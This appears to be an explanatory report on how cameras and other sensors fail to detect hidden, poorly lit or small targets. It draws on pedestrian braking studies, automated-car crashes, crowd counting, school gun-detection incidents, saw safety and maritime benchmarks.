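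A tracker can keep a pedestrian on its list while the person walks behind something. At 1.5 metres a second, passing behind a 5-metre van takes 3.3 seconds, or 33 frames at ten frames a second. The tracker that Salay and colleagues studied drops an object after nine misses in a row, so it would drop the pedestrian long before they reached the far end of the van. Keeping every lost object for longer would fill the list with objects that are no longer there. A better rule is to keep the pedestrian for as long as the van could be blocking the camera's view. Even then, the predicted position soon becomes uncertain, because the pedestrian may stop, turn round or start to run. Tracking also cannot help if the camera never saw the pedestrian before the van hid them.

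### When nothing is visible

No detector that works from a single viewpoint can find a person who is completely hidden. The speed of the car then decides whether it can stop once the person appears. A car travelling at speed v, with a delay of t before the brakes act and a deceleration of a, needs a distance of

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

Suppose a child runs out 15 metres ahead, the delay is 0.5 seconds and the car brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. At 12 m/s (43 km/h), the car covers 6 metres before it starts to brake and 9 metres while braking, so it stops just in time. At 50 km/h, it would hit the child at about 29 km/h. The table shows the highest speed at which the car can stop in time, including on the slippery road that Feifel and colleagues assumed, where it can brake at only 2.9 m/s².

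| Child appears at | Dry road | Slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 21 km/h | 15 km/h |
| 10 m | 33 km/h | 23 km/h |
| 15 m | 43 km/h | 29 km/h |
| 25 m | 59 km/h | 39 km/h |

A better detector can shorten the delay, but even with no delay, the car could stop within 15 metres on a dry road only if it were travelling at 56 km/h or less. With the delay, that limit is 43 km/h, and it falls to 37 km/h if the detector needs another 0.3 seconds because only the child's head is visible at first.

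The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes one example, a crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. A driverless Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in clear daylight near a school. A nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue, ran between it and the large SUV in front, and entered the road. The Waymo car braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

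Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. Using a model, the company estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison takes the car's approach speed as given. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reports in its *ODI Resume* (2026) that it opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

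The speed limit at the site was 25 mph, but a 15-mph zone had ended about 12 metres earlier. With the delay and braking assumed above, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 7 metres, and a car going 15 mph would have stopped within that distance. The real delay and braking may have differed, and the child was moving too, but the calculation shows how much a small difference in approach speed can matter.

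### Slowing down for people who may not be there

An occlusion-aware planner marks the areas the sensors can't see, assumes someone may be there, and calculates every position that person could reach in the next few seconds. It then accepts only manoeuvres from which the car could still avoid a collision.

Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, note three crashes in 2023 and 2024 between Waymo cars and road users hidden by a bus, a delivery truck and an SUV. From the plans that let the car stop safely if somebody appears, their planner chooses the one that works best if nobody does. They tested it in a simulation of a car approaching the crest of a hill, where the view shrinks from 50 metres to 15. The car's target speed was 15 m/s (54 km/h) and it could brake at 5 m/s², so it needed about 25 metres to stop.

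A planner that considered only visible objects kept its speed and couldn't stop in time for a stationary car hidden behind a crest. Adding a safety check for hidden cars prevented the collision, but the planner began emergency braking even when the road was clear, then accelerated rapidly again. A new planner slowed down gradually beforehand and could still stop in time.

The planner's guarantee holds only if the car detects everything in its line of sight, which is far from true for partly hidden pedestrians. Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating a margin of the visible area as hidden too. The guarantee also covers only hidden road users who obey the traffic rules, and a child running out between parked cars may not. Preparing for that child everywhere would make driving very slow. If someone could step out 5 metres ahead at any moment, the car could go no faster than 21 km/h along a whole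 row of parked cars, according to the stopping-distance table.

*OcclusionCBF* (2026) reports tests on small physical robots of a safety filter that changes a robot's commands when a hidden obstacle could otherwise reach it. At a crossing where a wall blocked the view, a robot that did not allow for hidden obstacles reacted too late and hit a second robot. With the filter, it steered away from the hidden area before it detected anything, and it reached its goal.

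### Borrowing another vehicle's view

When a van hides a pedestrian from one car, a car on the other side of the van or a camera on a lamp post may have a clear view. Cooperative perception uses radio links to share such views. The cars and roadside cameras can send raw sensor data, features computed by a neural network, or only the bounding boxes of detected objects. Raw data preserves the most information but needs the most bandwidth.

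Results on real recordings are encouraging but hard to compare. *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (2026) lists scores on V2X-Real, a dataset recorded by vehicles and roadside sensors. At a lenient IoU threshold of 0.3, pedestrian AP was 25.5 without sharing and 30.0 to 57.4 with it. The methods use different detectors, so sharing may explain only part of the gain. The four sharing methods whose scores come from the same publication as the no-sharing score beat it by 5 to 11 points.

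Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) connected several such systems to a driving simulator in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*. The car had a collision on 36.8% of routes using only its own sensors, and on 26.3% to 31.6% with sharing. When messages arrived late or partners misjudged their own position, the rate rose to as much as 42.1%, higher than without sharing. In one scene, sharing allowed the car to stop for a hidden pedestrian, but with a position error, it misjudged where the pedestrian was and hit them. The rates are all multiples of one nineteenth, so the test may have included only 19 routes, and the gap between 36.8% and 26.3% may be just two collisions.

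Small errors matter when a car relies on a partner's view. If the partner misjudges its heading by one degree, a pedestrian 50 metres from the partner appears almost 0.9 metres to one side, which can be enough to place them on the kerb instead of the road, or the reverse. In the same study, cameras also performed worse than lidar. With late fusion, in which the partners exchange finished bounding boxes, AP was 0.73 with cameras and 0.96 with lidar.

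Sharing also needs many participants. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, used recorded traffic from Chinese intersections and American roads to estimate how the danger from hidden road users falls as more vehicles are connected. Their risk measure rises with relative speed, falls with the square of the distance, and adds up for as long as one road user can't see the other. In the riskiest tenth of cases in each of 12 scenarios, 65 to 82% of the risk remained when half the vehicles were connected, and 16 to 42% remained when 90% were.

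The benefit is small until many vehicles are connected, because a warning needs one connected vehicle to see the danger and another to receive the message. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore propose broadcasting warnings to vehicles that don't share data. In their simulation, broadcasting with 25% of vehicles connected worked better than sharing only among connected vehicles with 75% connected. They assumed that messages arrive instantly, although the driving simulations suggest that delays can cancel much of the benefit. In the scenario with merging lanes, a quarter of the risk remained even with every vehicle connected, because some vehicles were hidden from all the others.

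## What do track tests and crash records show about cars?

Crash records and tests of complete cars come closer to measuring how often cars hit people than benchmarks do, since benchmarks count only the pedestrians a detector misses. Most of this evidence concerns automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when the car detects an imminent collision. Pedestrian AEB uses a camera, a radar or both to detect people on foot.

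### Fewer crashes, except on unlit roads

*Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) examined nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes with pedestrians. The cars were 2017 to 2020 models on which pedestrian AEB was optional, so Cicchino could compare cars that were otherwise the same. Cars with the system hit pedestrians 27% less often per insured year, and a second method based on comparing types of crash gave almost the same result.

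The analysis controlled for headlight quality and the driver's age and gender. Otherwise, an apparent benefit of AEB might have come from better headlights sold in the same options package.

Cicchino works for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) gives the results for nearly 650 of the crashes, where the records included the lighting, the speed limit and what the car was doing.

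| Condition | Odds of hitting a pedestrian, with AEB |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% lower |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial light | 33% lower |
| Night, no street lighting | No difference |
| Speed limit up to 25 mph (40 km/h) | 32% lower |
| Speed limit 30–35 mph (48–56 km/h) | 34% lower |
| Speed limit 50 mph (80 km/h) or more | No difference |
| Car turning | No difference |

About three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen at night, so a system that fails in the dark prevents fewer deaths than you would expect from its overall performance.

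People who pay extra for a safety system may also drive more carefully, in ways that age and gender don't capture. That could explain part of the reduction in pedestrian crashes during daylight. But careful drivers would presumably hit fewer people on unlit roads too, and no such difference appeared there.

The result for unlit roads is less certain than it looks. If 100 of the 650 crashes happened on them, half involving cars with AEB, an estimate of "no difference" would be compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of about half. Unlit roads also tend to be fast, and the system showed no benefit on fast roads either, so speed may explain part of the lack of benefit.

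### Has the gap closed in newer cars?

Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025), in *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash*, studied Swedish crashes from 2012 to 2022 involving cars from the same model years. They didn't know how far the cars had driven in the dark, so they estimated how much each group of cars was on the road from how often its cars were hit from behind, a type of crash that pedestrian AEB can't influence. This method is called induced exposure.

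In darkness, cars with AEB hit 166 pedestrians and were rear-ended 283 times, a ratio of 0.59. Cars without AEB hit 658 pedestrians and were rear-ended 932 times, a ratio of 0.71. The ratio was 17% lower with AEB, which is the estimated reduction in pedestrian crashes in darkness. In daylight, the estimated reduction was 20%.

The two studies are compatible. The gap may still be large, because the margin of error in darkness was 18 percentage points either way, so the true effect there could be zero. "Darkness" also included streets with lamps, where Cicchino had found a benefit too.

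A much larger American study is no more conclusive about darkness. PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US road safety regulator, combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) estimates that AEB reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 9% (95% confidence interval 3 to 14%), and crashes into the back of other vehicles by 49%.

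The pedestrian figure may be lower than Cicchino's partly because it includes cyclists and scooter users, whom some systems aren't designed to detect. It also depends heavily on statistical adjustment. Cars with pedestrian AEB had 4,168 of the relevant crashes and were hit from behind in another 290,485. Cars without it had 12,883 and 660,072. The ratio of the first number to the second was 26% lower for cars with AEB, but only 9% lower after PARTS adjusted for differences in vehicles, drivers and conditions. Amin and colleagues compared raw ratios, so their 20% estimate may be too high.

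PARTS found no difference in effectiveness between light conditions, or between model years 2015–2019 and 2020–2023. However, it says it had too few crashes to detect differences by light, even for cars with automatic high beams on unlit roads. PARTS's follow-up, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), estimates a 10% reduction in fatal and serious crashes, but with a wide margin of error. Crash records therefore don't yet show whether newer cars have closed the gap on unlit roads.

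### Braking for a dummy in the dark

On a test track, engineers can change the light while keeping everything else the same. IIHS drove eight small SUVs from the 2019 to 2022 model years towards a pedestrian dummy on a covered track in full darkness, first with high beams and then with low beams. Apart from one car that used only radar, the SUVs generally performed worse than in daylight, enough to lower the top daytime rating of "superior" to "advanced" with high beams and "basic" with low beams.

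The type of sensor did not predict the result. The two best cars in the dark, a Toyota C-HR and a Ford Bronco Sport, combined a camera with radar, but three other cars with both sensors did no better than the two that had only cameras. The radar-only Volkswagen Taos performed about as well in the dark as by day, but its daytime result was the worst of the eight. Good headlights didn't guarantee a good result either. The C-HR outperformed every other car on low beams even when fitted with headlights that IIHS rates as poor.

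Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, analysed a larger set of IIHS tests, with 5,894 runs by 212 vehicles from model years 2018 to 2023. Using a statistical model, they estimate that the average system can brake in time below 67 km/h by day, but only below 49 km/h at night on low beams. With high beams, the limit at night was the same as by day. Since the two night conditions differed mainly in the headlight setting, this is strong evidence that a lack of light causes much of the drop in braking performance at night.

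Performance has improved since the first tests. When IIHS introduced night-time ratings in August 2022, only four of 23 vehicles earned "superior", and more than half earned "basic" or no credit, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022). In 2025, AAA, the American motoring organisation, repeated its 2019 test with newer versions of the same four models. The cars drove at 40 km/h on low beams, with no street lighting, towards an adult dummy crossing at walking pace. The table shows how many runs ended without a collision, according to AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025).

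| Car | Night, 2019 test | Night, 2025 test | Day, 2025 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All four | 0% | 60% | 90% |

Four models with five runs each are too few to estimate how well new cars perform in general, but they show large differences between models. The Camry did as well at night as by day, while the Malibu hit the dummy in four of five runs.

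The measurements also show that a car can detect the dummy and still brake too late to avoid it. By day, the Accord began to brake 11 to 12 metres from the dummy in every run. At night, it didn't react in two runs and braked later in the other three, in one case only 5.9 metres from the dummy. Stopping from 40 km/h takes about 6.3 metres even at a deceleration of 1 g (9.8 m/s²), so the car hit the dummy in that run. Braking had slowed it to 17.5 km/h, compared with roughly 40 km/h in the two runs without braking.

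### Reflective clothing can make detection worse

Road workers wear reflective strips so that drivers can see them at night. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested whether such clothing also helps AEB. They drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards a dummy crossing the road. It wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. Lamps added an average of 0, 10 or 20 lux (a unit of the light falling on a surface) at the crossing. US federal guidance recommends 20 lux for a pedestrian crossing.

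The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester hit it in one run (2%). Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed for the dummy with reflective strips. When the dummy wore black and the crossing had no lamps, switching from low to high beams increased the average speed reduction from zero to 40% in the CR-V and from 30% to 68% in the CX-5.

More light from lamps didn't always help. Claims Journal's *High-Visibility Clothing May Thwart Pedestrian Crash Prevention Sensors* (2025) reports that, with the dummy in white, the CR-V slowed more at 10 lux than at 20, and the CX-5 slowed less as the lighting increased. The CR-V never slowed for the dummy in the reflective jacket. The jacket helped the CX-5 at 0 and 10 lux, but at 20 lux the car did better with the dummy in black.

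Kidd and Spivey suggest that the sensors may be inadequate or the detection software too "brittle" to handle variations in how people look at night. The software explanation fits the pattern, since a shortage of light can't explain why a brighter target is harder to detect. Reflective material sends headlight beams back towards the car, so a camera may record bright, separate stripes with a nearly black body between them. If the detector's training images contained few such figures, this would be a case of domain shift. Kidd and Spivey didn't look inside the systems, so their experiment can't confirm this.

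AAA's results show the same variation between models. At night, with the dummy in a high-visibility shirt and trousers, the Accord's successes fell from two out of five runs to none, and it gave no warning in any of the five. The Malibu's successes rose from one to three and the Tesla's from four to five, while the Camry avoided the dummy every time. By day, none of the four cars did worse with the dummy in this clothing.

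### Testing the sensors separately from the brakes

A car may hit a dummy because its sensors missed it or because its software didn't apply the brakes after they detected it, and the collision alone doesn't show which. In all five daytime runs, for example, the Tesla warned its driver at least 23 metres from the dummy, so it had evidently detected something, but it never braked automatically. In three runs, it slowed just enough to miss the dummy by 14 to 22 centimetres because the test driver had released the accelerator. In the other two, it hit the dummy at about 26 km/h.

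Perez, Aparicio and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, recorded the sensors' output directly. IDIADA, a Spanish testing company, collaborated on the work with Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe. The researchers mounted a production camera, with its own detection software, and a long-range radar on a car, and compared both with satellite positioning accurate to 2 centimetres. The detection rate was the share of a sensor's readings that placed the target close to its true position.

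At night, the camera's detection rate fell sharply, and its estimates of the target's distance and speed became less accurate. Darkness had no significant effect on the radar, which sends out its own radio waves at 76 to 81 GHz. Because the test involved no braking software, the decline must have come from the camera or its detection software.

The experiment used cars as targets, not pedestrians, and tested only one model of each sensor. It also doesn't show that radar can replace a camera. The Taos in the IIHS test was equally steady in the dark but had the weakest daytime result.

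### Where crash records and track tests agree

Track tests and crash records both show that AEB works less well on dark roads lit only by low beams, and that extra light can restore much of its lost benefit. In the crash records, AEB prevented as large a share of crashes under artificial light as in daylight. On the track, high beams brought average braking performance back to the daytime level. The clothing test is a partial exception, because street lighting helped only some combinations of car and clothing.

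The track results also help explain why AEB brought no benefit at speed limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more. Even in daylight, the average system could stop in time only from speeds below 67 km/h, so better night vision alone would not prevent many of the crashes on fast, unlit roads.

Track tests and crash records give different estimates of how much AEB helps overall. In AAA's daytime runs, cars avoided 90% of collisions, but Cicchino found only 32% fewer pedestrian crashes in daylight. The cars in the crash study were older, which may explain some of the difference. The track was also much easier than a street. The road was straight and dry, a single adult dummy crossed in full view, and the driver released the accelerator within half a second of a warning. A high score on the track therefore doesn't show what share of real crashes a system will prevent.

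Crash records cover the full variety of real streets, but they show little about why a car failed to stop. They show whether a car was built with AEB, but not whether the driver had switched it off or the camera detected the pedestrian. Injuries provide indirect evidence, because if AEB often braked too late to avoid a crash, pedestrians hit by cars with AEB should have milder injuries. In Swedish hospital data, Amin and colleagues found serious injuries in 12.3% of pedestrians hit by cars with AEB and 11.9% of those hit by cars without it. The researchers suggest that the system either prevented a crash or didn't brake at all. But only 138 of the injured pedestrians had been hit by cars with AEB, and the system may have prevented the milder crashes, which would hide any reduction in injuries in the remaining ones.

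### Automated cars at dawn and dusk

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) matched each of 548 crashes of automated cars in California with five crashes of ordinary cars at the same or a similar location, on the same day of the week and at a similar time of day. The odds that a crash had happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for the automated cars (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 10.79). Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that sensors may adapt too slowly to changing light, or that shadows and reflections may cause errors.

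The study contains only crashes, so it compares when crashes happen, not how often they happen per kilometre. It therefore doesn't show that an automated car is five times as likely as a human driver to crash at dusk. Suppose automated cars do 10% of their driving at dawn and dusk and human drivers do 5%. Even if both groups crash equally often per kilometre in every kind of light, the share of crashes at dawn and dusk will be twice as high for the automated cars. The same analysis found that the odds of a crash being in rain were a third as high for automated cars as for human drivers. That could mean that automated cars cope well with rain, or that companies often kept them off the road when it rained.

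Matching by time of day should reduce the problem, but it also makes dawn and daylight harder to compare. Two crashes at the same hour on the same date happened in nearly the same light, so a difference between dawn and daylight can appear only where the matching was loose, for example between summer and winter. The estimate may therefore depend on a small number of cases. In the full data, which also include cars with driver assistance, 3.5% of the automated vehicles' crashes happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% for ordinary cars. If the share was similar among the 548 matched crashes, only about 19 happened in that light.

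Crash reporting also differs between the groups. California requires companies that test automated cars to report any collision that causes damage or injury, while many minor crashes between ordinary cars are never reported to the police. Many of the reported crashes are also not evidence about the automated car's perception. Of 319 rear-end crashes between an automated car and an ordinary one, the ordinary car ran into the automated one in 252. The automated car ran into the ordinary one in the other 67, and a person was driving it in 72% of those.

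## How do surveillance cameras and robots cope with the same conditions?

A car's camera looks along the road from about windscreen height. A surveillance camera usually hangs several metres up, so it can see over parked cars and over the people in front. It is also usually fixed in place, so software can compare each frame with earlier pictures of the same scene, and a long exposure at night blurs only the things that move.

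For surveillance cameras, the main drawback is distance, because one camera often covers a whole hall or car park. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide that spans 90 degrees (a focal length of 960 pixels), a pistol 20 centimetres long covers 38 pixels at 5 metres, 19 at 10 metres and 10 at 20 metres. If the detector first shrinks the picture to 640 pixels wide, only about 13, 6 and 3 pixels remain.

Most surveillance cameras also compress their video heavily, storing most frames as changes from earlier ones. Random noise changes in every frame, so a noisy night scene uses up much of the available data rate, and the encoder discards fine detail to stay within the limit. Many cameras also switch on infrared lamps in the dark and record in black and white. A person 20 metres from the lamp receives a quarter of the light that reaches someone at 10 metres, while a nearby wall may saturate the sensor.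 Clothes can reflect infrared differently from visible light, so the picture may look unlike the photographs the detector was trained on.

Robots often work at close range, where a hand or tool fills much of the picture but also crosses it quickly. If a wrist-mounted camera with a focal length of 600 pixels passes an object 30 centimetres away at half a metre a second, the object moves across the image at 1,000 pixels a second, ten times as fast as the walking pedestrian in the earlier example. A 10-millisecond exposure blurs it by 10 pixels. Dust, tools and the robot's own arm can also block the view.

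### Where people go missing in a crowd count

Cameras help count people passing through entrances at large events, and a count that is too low could let a dangerous crowd build up. In *GateTrace*, He, Yu and Wong (2026) started with videos of the tunnels in a football stadium. Their system counted 103 of 129 crossings by clearly visible people (80%), but only 40 of 138 by mostly hidden people (29%). The videos' labels didn't follow each person from frame to frame, so the researchers couldn't check whether a count belonged to the right person. They therefore turned to MOT20, a public set of crowd videos with such labels.

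The tested systems count people who cross a virtual line. They search the tracker's paths for any that lead from one side of the line to the other, then discard some of these possible crossings, for example if the person doesn't get at least a fifth of a body height into the region beyond the line. GateTrace applies similar rules to the hand-labelled paths to produce a list of true crossings. It then searches for a count that matches each true crossing in person and direction, to within one second and one body height.

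The table shows the share of 3,948 true crossings that each of three systems counted. Two of the systems are the trackers OC-SORT and ByteTrack, which received boxes from the same detector. The third is ByteTrack with adjusted thresholds and a step that joins broken paths.

| Share of the person visible | OC-SORT | ByteTrack | Adjusted system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 19% | 33% | 43% |
| 25–50% | 56% | 72% | 82% |
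| 50–75% | 79% | 88% | 93% |
| 75% or more | 93% | 95% | 97% |

BASE, a tracker tuned on MOT20 itself, counted 78% of the least visible group. However, it also uses later frames to fill gaps in a path, which would delay a live count.

At these rates, the undercount grows as people hide one another. If 10% of the people at a gate were in the least visible group and the rest were in the most visible one, ByteTrack would count 89% of them. If half were in the least visible group, it would count 64%. An operator who corrected the count by a fixed factor worked out on a quiet day would still badly underestimate a dense crowd.

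He and colleagues also traced where each crossing was lost. ByteTrack missed 287 crossings in the least visible group. In 117 of them (41%), GateTrace found no box near the crossing that it could link to the person. The detector may have missed the person, non-maximum suppression may have deleted the box, or the box may have been too inaccurate. Another 52 had boxes, but the path never changed sides. The depth check rejected 34 more. In 54 others, the system recorded a crossing at the right time and place, but GateTrace couldn't confirm that it belonged to the right person.

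Loosening the final checks recovers few people. Without them, BASE counted 127 of the 180 least visible crossings in two other MOT20 videos, up from 114, but the share of its counts that matched the list fell from about 96% to 77%. That drop overstates the harm, because most of the extra counts were short steps across the line that the list had left out.

Missing detections reduce the count of crossings more when they come in blocks, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on consecutive misses. In a control test, He and colleagues deleted half of each person's hand-labelled boxes. The system still counted 90% of all crossings when the deletions were scattered, but only 22% when they came in blocks. The size of the difference depends partly on the counting rule, which discards the record of which side a person was on after a gap of more than half a second.

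For the most hidden people, even the list of true crossings is uncertain. Two of the researchers separately reviewed videos of 34 such crossings, and both confirmed only 18. ByteTrack missed 8 of those 18, but none of the 18 confirmed crossings by clearly visible people.

### The undetected gun at Antioch High School

A pistol is much smaller than a person, and its owner usually hides it. Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches the pictures from existing security cameras for visible guns. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that the company's monitoring staff review likely detections and forward them to the school, whose officials decide whether to involve the police.

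On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, and then killed himself. The school had Omnilert's software, but it didn't detect the gun before the shooting. The district and the company gave different explanations:

- **The district.** A spokesperson said that the software failed to detect the pistol because the attacker was too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025).
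- **The company, in early 2025.** Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told CNN that the gun was not visible to the cameras and that the software had not malfunctioned (Musa, in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*).
- **The company, in 2026.** In a statement published by WPLN News, Omnilert said that its software ran on about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of these was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room. The company believes that the attacker kept the gun concealed until the shooting.

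In all three accounts, the gun was not visible enough to detect, but the remedy depends on which account is right. If the camera pointed elsewhere, no software could have found the gun. If the gun was in the picture but covered only a few pixels, a sharper camera or a detector that works at full resolution might have found it. Omnilert points out that the same cafeteria camera later detected guns drawn by police officers. This shows the software was running, but not that it could have recognised a pistol at the attacker's distance.

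The district and Omnilert also each have reason to favor their own account, since the district chose which cameras to equip and Omnilert is defending a lawsuit. A student wounded in the shooting sued in May 2026, alleging that Omnilert had not adequately disclosed limits caused by camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility. According to Matthews, these allegations remain unproven.

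Better coverage might not have left much time to react. Fraser says the software detects a visible gun in less than a second and usually starts an emergency response within 20 seconds. But Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told CNN that attackers typically draw a concealed gun just before using it. Visual detection is more likely to work when someone carries a gun openly through the grounds or corridors, which is the case the Nashville district had in mind when it defended the system.

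### The snack bag in Baltimore County

The opposite error, a false alarm, occurred outside Kenwood High School in Maryland on 20 October 2025. At 7:04 p.m., about 40 minutes after sunset, Omnilert's gun-detection software flagged a 16-year-old student who had been eating crisps after football practice. A later lawsuit alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. The company's monitoring staff looked at the image and forwarded the alert to the school system.

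An Omnilert spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way the student held it made it look like a gun, even to people who knew it wasn't. Police showed the student the image, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert declined to share the image with the newspaper, citing its privacy policy.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded in November 2025 that the bag itself had not triggered the alert. The Baltimore Banner reported that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an item that extended slightly beyond the fingers. Matthews adds that the item's reflective surface contributed.

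This was a recognition error, because the object was in the picture but the software assigned it to the wrong class. Poor light may have made the mistake more likely, since it can hide the print on a bag while leaving its outline and a metallic shine visible. The alert still contained enough information for a person to judge it correctly. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) states that two school safety officials and a police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it by 7:06 p.m.

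At 7:17 p.m., the principal, who had not noticed that the alert had been cancelled, reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived six minutes later, pointed their guns at the student and handcuffed him. The inspector general found that enlarging the image on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. Either a better detector or a clearer message would have kept the student from being handcuffed and searched.

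### False alarms are easier to count than missed guns

Even a very accurate detector produces many false alarms when real guns are rare. Suppose 7,000 cameras, roughly the number in Baltimore County's schools, each deliver one picture a second for ten hours a day. At 252 million pictures a day, an error in one out of ten million would still cause about 25 false alarms daily. Raising the confidence threshold would reduce false alarms but cause the detector to miss more guns.

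The inspector general's figures fit this pattern. According to Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school system in the two years to November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Together, these figures mean that fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects led to such a call. Some of the others were replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were mistakes.

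The number of false positives a district reports also depends on how it defines them. The school safety director of Charles County, also in Maryland, told The Baltimore Banner that the same software had produced no false positives there. He described contacting parents when the system flagged students with toy weapons, so his district evidently counts a toy gun as a correct detection.

The miss rate is harder to establish, since a school rarely learns about a gun that passed a camera unnoticed. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) surveyed the state's 24 school systems, four of which used AI to search their video. It reports that school systems typically equip only some of their cameras with weapon detection, that a person must check every alert, and that no definitive research shows that these systems reduce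 incidents. Seven school systems reported greater safety, but their answers covered metal detectors as well as cameras.

There is far less public field evidence for weapon detection than for cars, where researchers could compare crash records with and without automatic braking. The evidence for weapon detection consists mainly of individual incidents, statements by the parties involved and alert figures from a single county. None of it includes a miss rate by distance or light level.

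### Hands near a saw blade

Accident data are even harder to find for camera systems that protect workers from machines, so the evidence comes from tests on images. One such system is for the dimension saw, a large table saw for cutting boards to size. It detects hands with a camera above the table and puts the saw into a safe state when a hand approaches the blade. A hand moving at 2 metres a second covers 20 centimetres in a tenth of a second, which is three frames at 30 frames a second. Missing three frames in a row, which may be harmless in a car, could therefore result in a worker losing a finger.

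Collecting pictures of every dangerous situation near a running saw is impractical, so Steckhan, Prajapati and colleagues built SemProbe, a tool that edits real photographs (*Semantic Robustness Probing via Inpainting*, 2026). The user marks part of a picture, such as the hand, and chooses a condition, such as "cut-resistant glove". An image-generating model repaints the marked area, and SemProbe runs the detector on the original and the edited picture. The researchers used it to test a YOLOv10 detector trained on overhead pictures of a saw table. The results table gives the changes in percentage points at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

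| Condition | Change in precision | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy sawdust | −26 | −39 |
| Cut-resistant glove | −15 | −27 |
| Low light | −12 | −20 |
| Motion blur on the hand | −1 | −1 |

Steckhan and colleagues report only the changes, not the starting values. If the detector originally found 95% of hands, heavy sawdust would reduce that to 56%. Precision also fell, and false detections near the blade could stop the saw unnecessarily. They consider glare relevant but publish no figure for it.

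The loss with gloves is probably a recognition error, since a glove covers the skin but leaves the outline of the hand fully visible. The most likely cause is that the training pictures contained too few gloved hands. Sawdust can cover the hand as well as change its appearance, so new training pictures can solve only part of that problem.

These figures are better for finding weaknesses than for predicting accidents. The image generator may change the shape of a hand while adding a glove, and a repainted dark area may lack the noise of a real dark image. Motion blur had a tiny effect in the saw test and caused heavy losses on Lu's street scenes, but the saw test altered only the hand, whereas Lu blurred the whole picture.

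### Glare and droplets at sea

Cameras on uncrewed vessels face strong glare from the water, spray on the lens, and fog combined with rain. The vessels can also use radar and a radio system through which ships broadcast their positions. However, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking* that yachts and fishing boats may not carry that system, and that radar can miss objects that reflect it weakly. Cameras therefore matter most for detecting small boats, which also cover the fewest pixels in the image.

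One benchmark applies 25 corruptions at five severities to three sets of images taken on the water. Fifteen of the corruptions come from the standard ImageNet-C set and ten are new, including some that combine two kinds of damage. The tests covered several sizes of YOLOv8 and three other families of fast detectors. On a dataset of ships called SeaShips, reduced contrast lowered the mAP of YOLOv8n, the smallest YOLOv8 model, by 43.0%. Adding raindrops increased the loss to 59.5%, so the drops removed about 29% of the mAP that remained after the contrast was reduced. Testing only one corruption at a time would have missed this additional loss. Larger models were more robust, as they were in most of the earlier tests.

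Reducing contrast in software, like darkening a finished picture, adds no sensor noise, so much of the 43% loss probably comes from domain shift rather than missing information.

### Robots without a separate detector

Some newer robots use a single neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and produces the robot's movements without a separate object detector. Because the network doesn't output bounding boxes that can be counted as hits or misses, a tester has to dim the lights, add noise or block the camera and then count completed tasks, collisions and unsafe movements.

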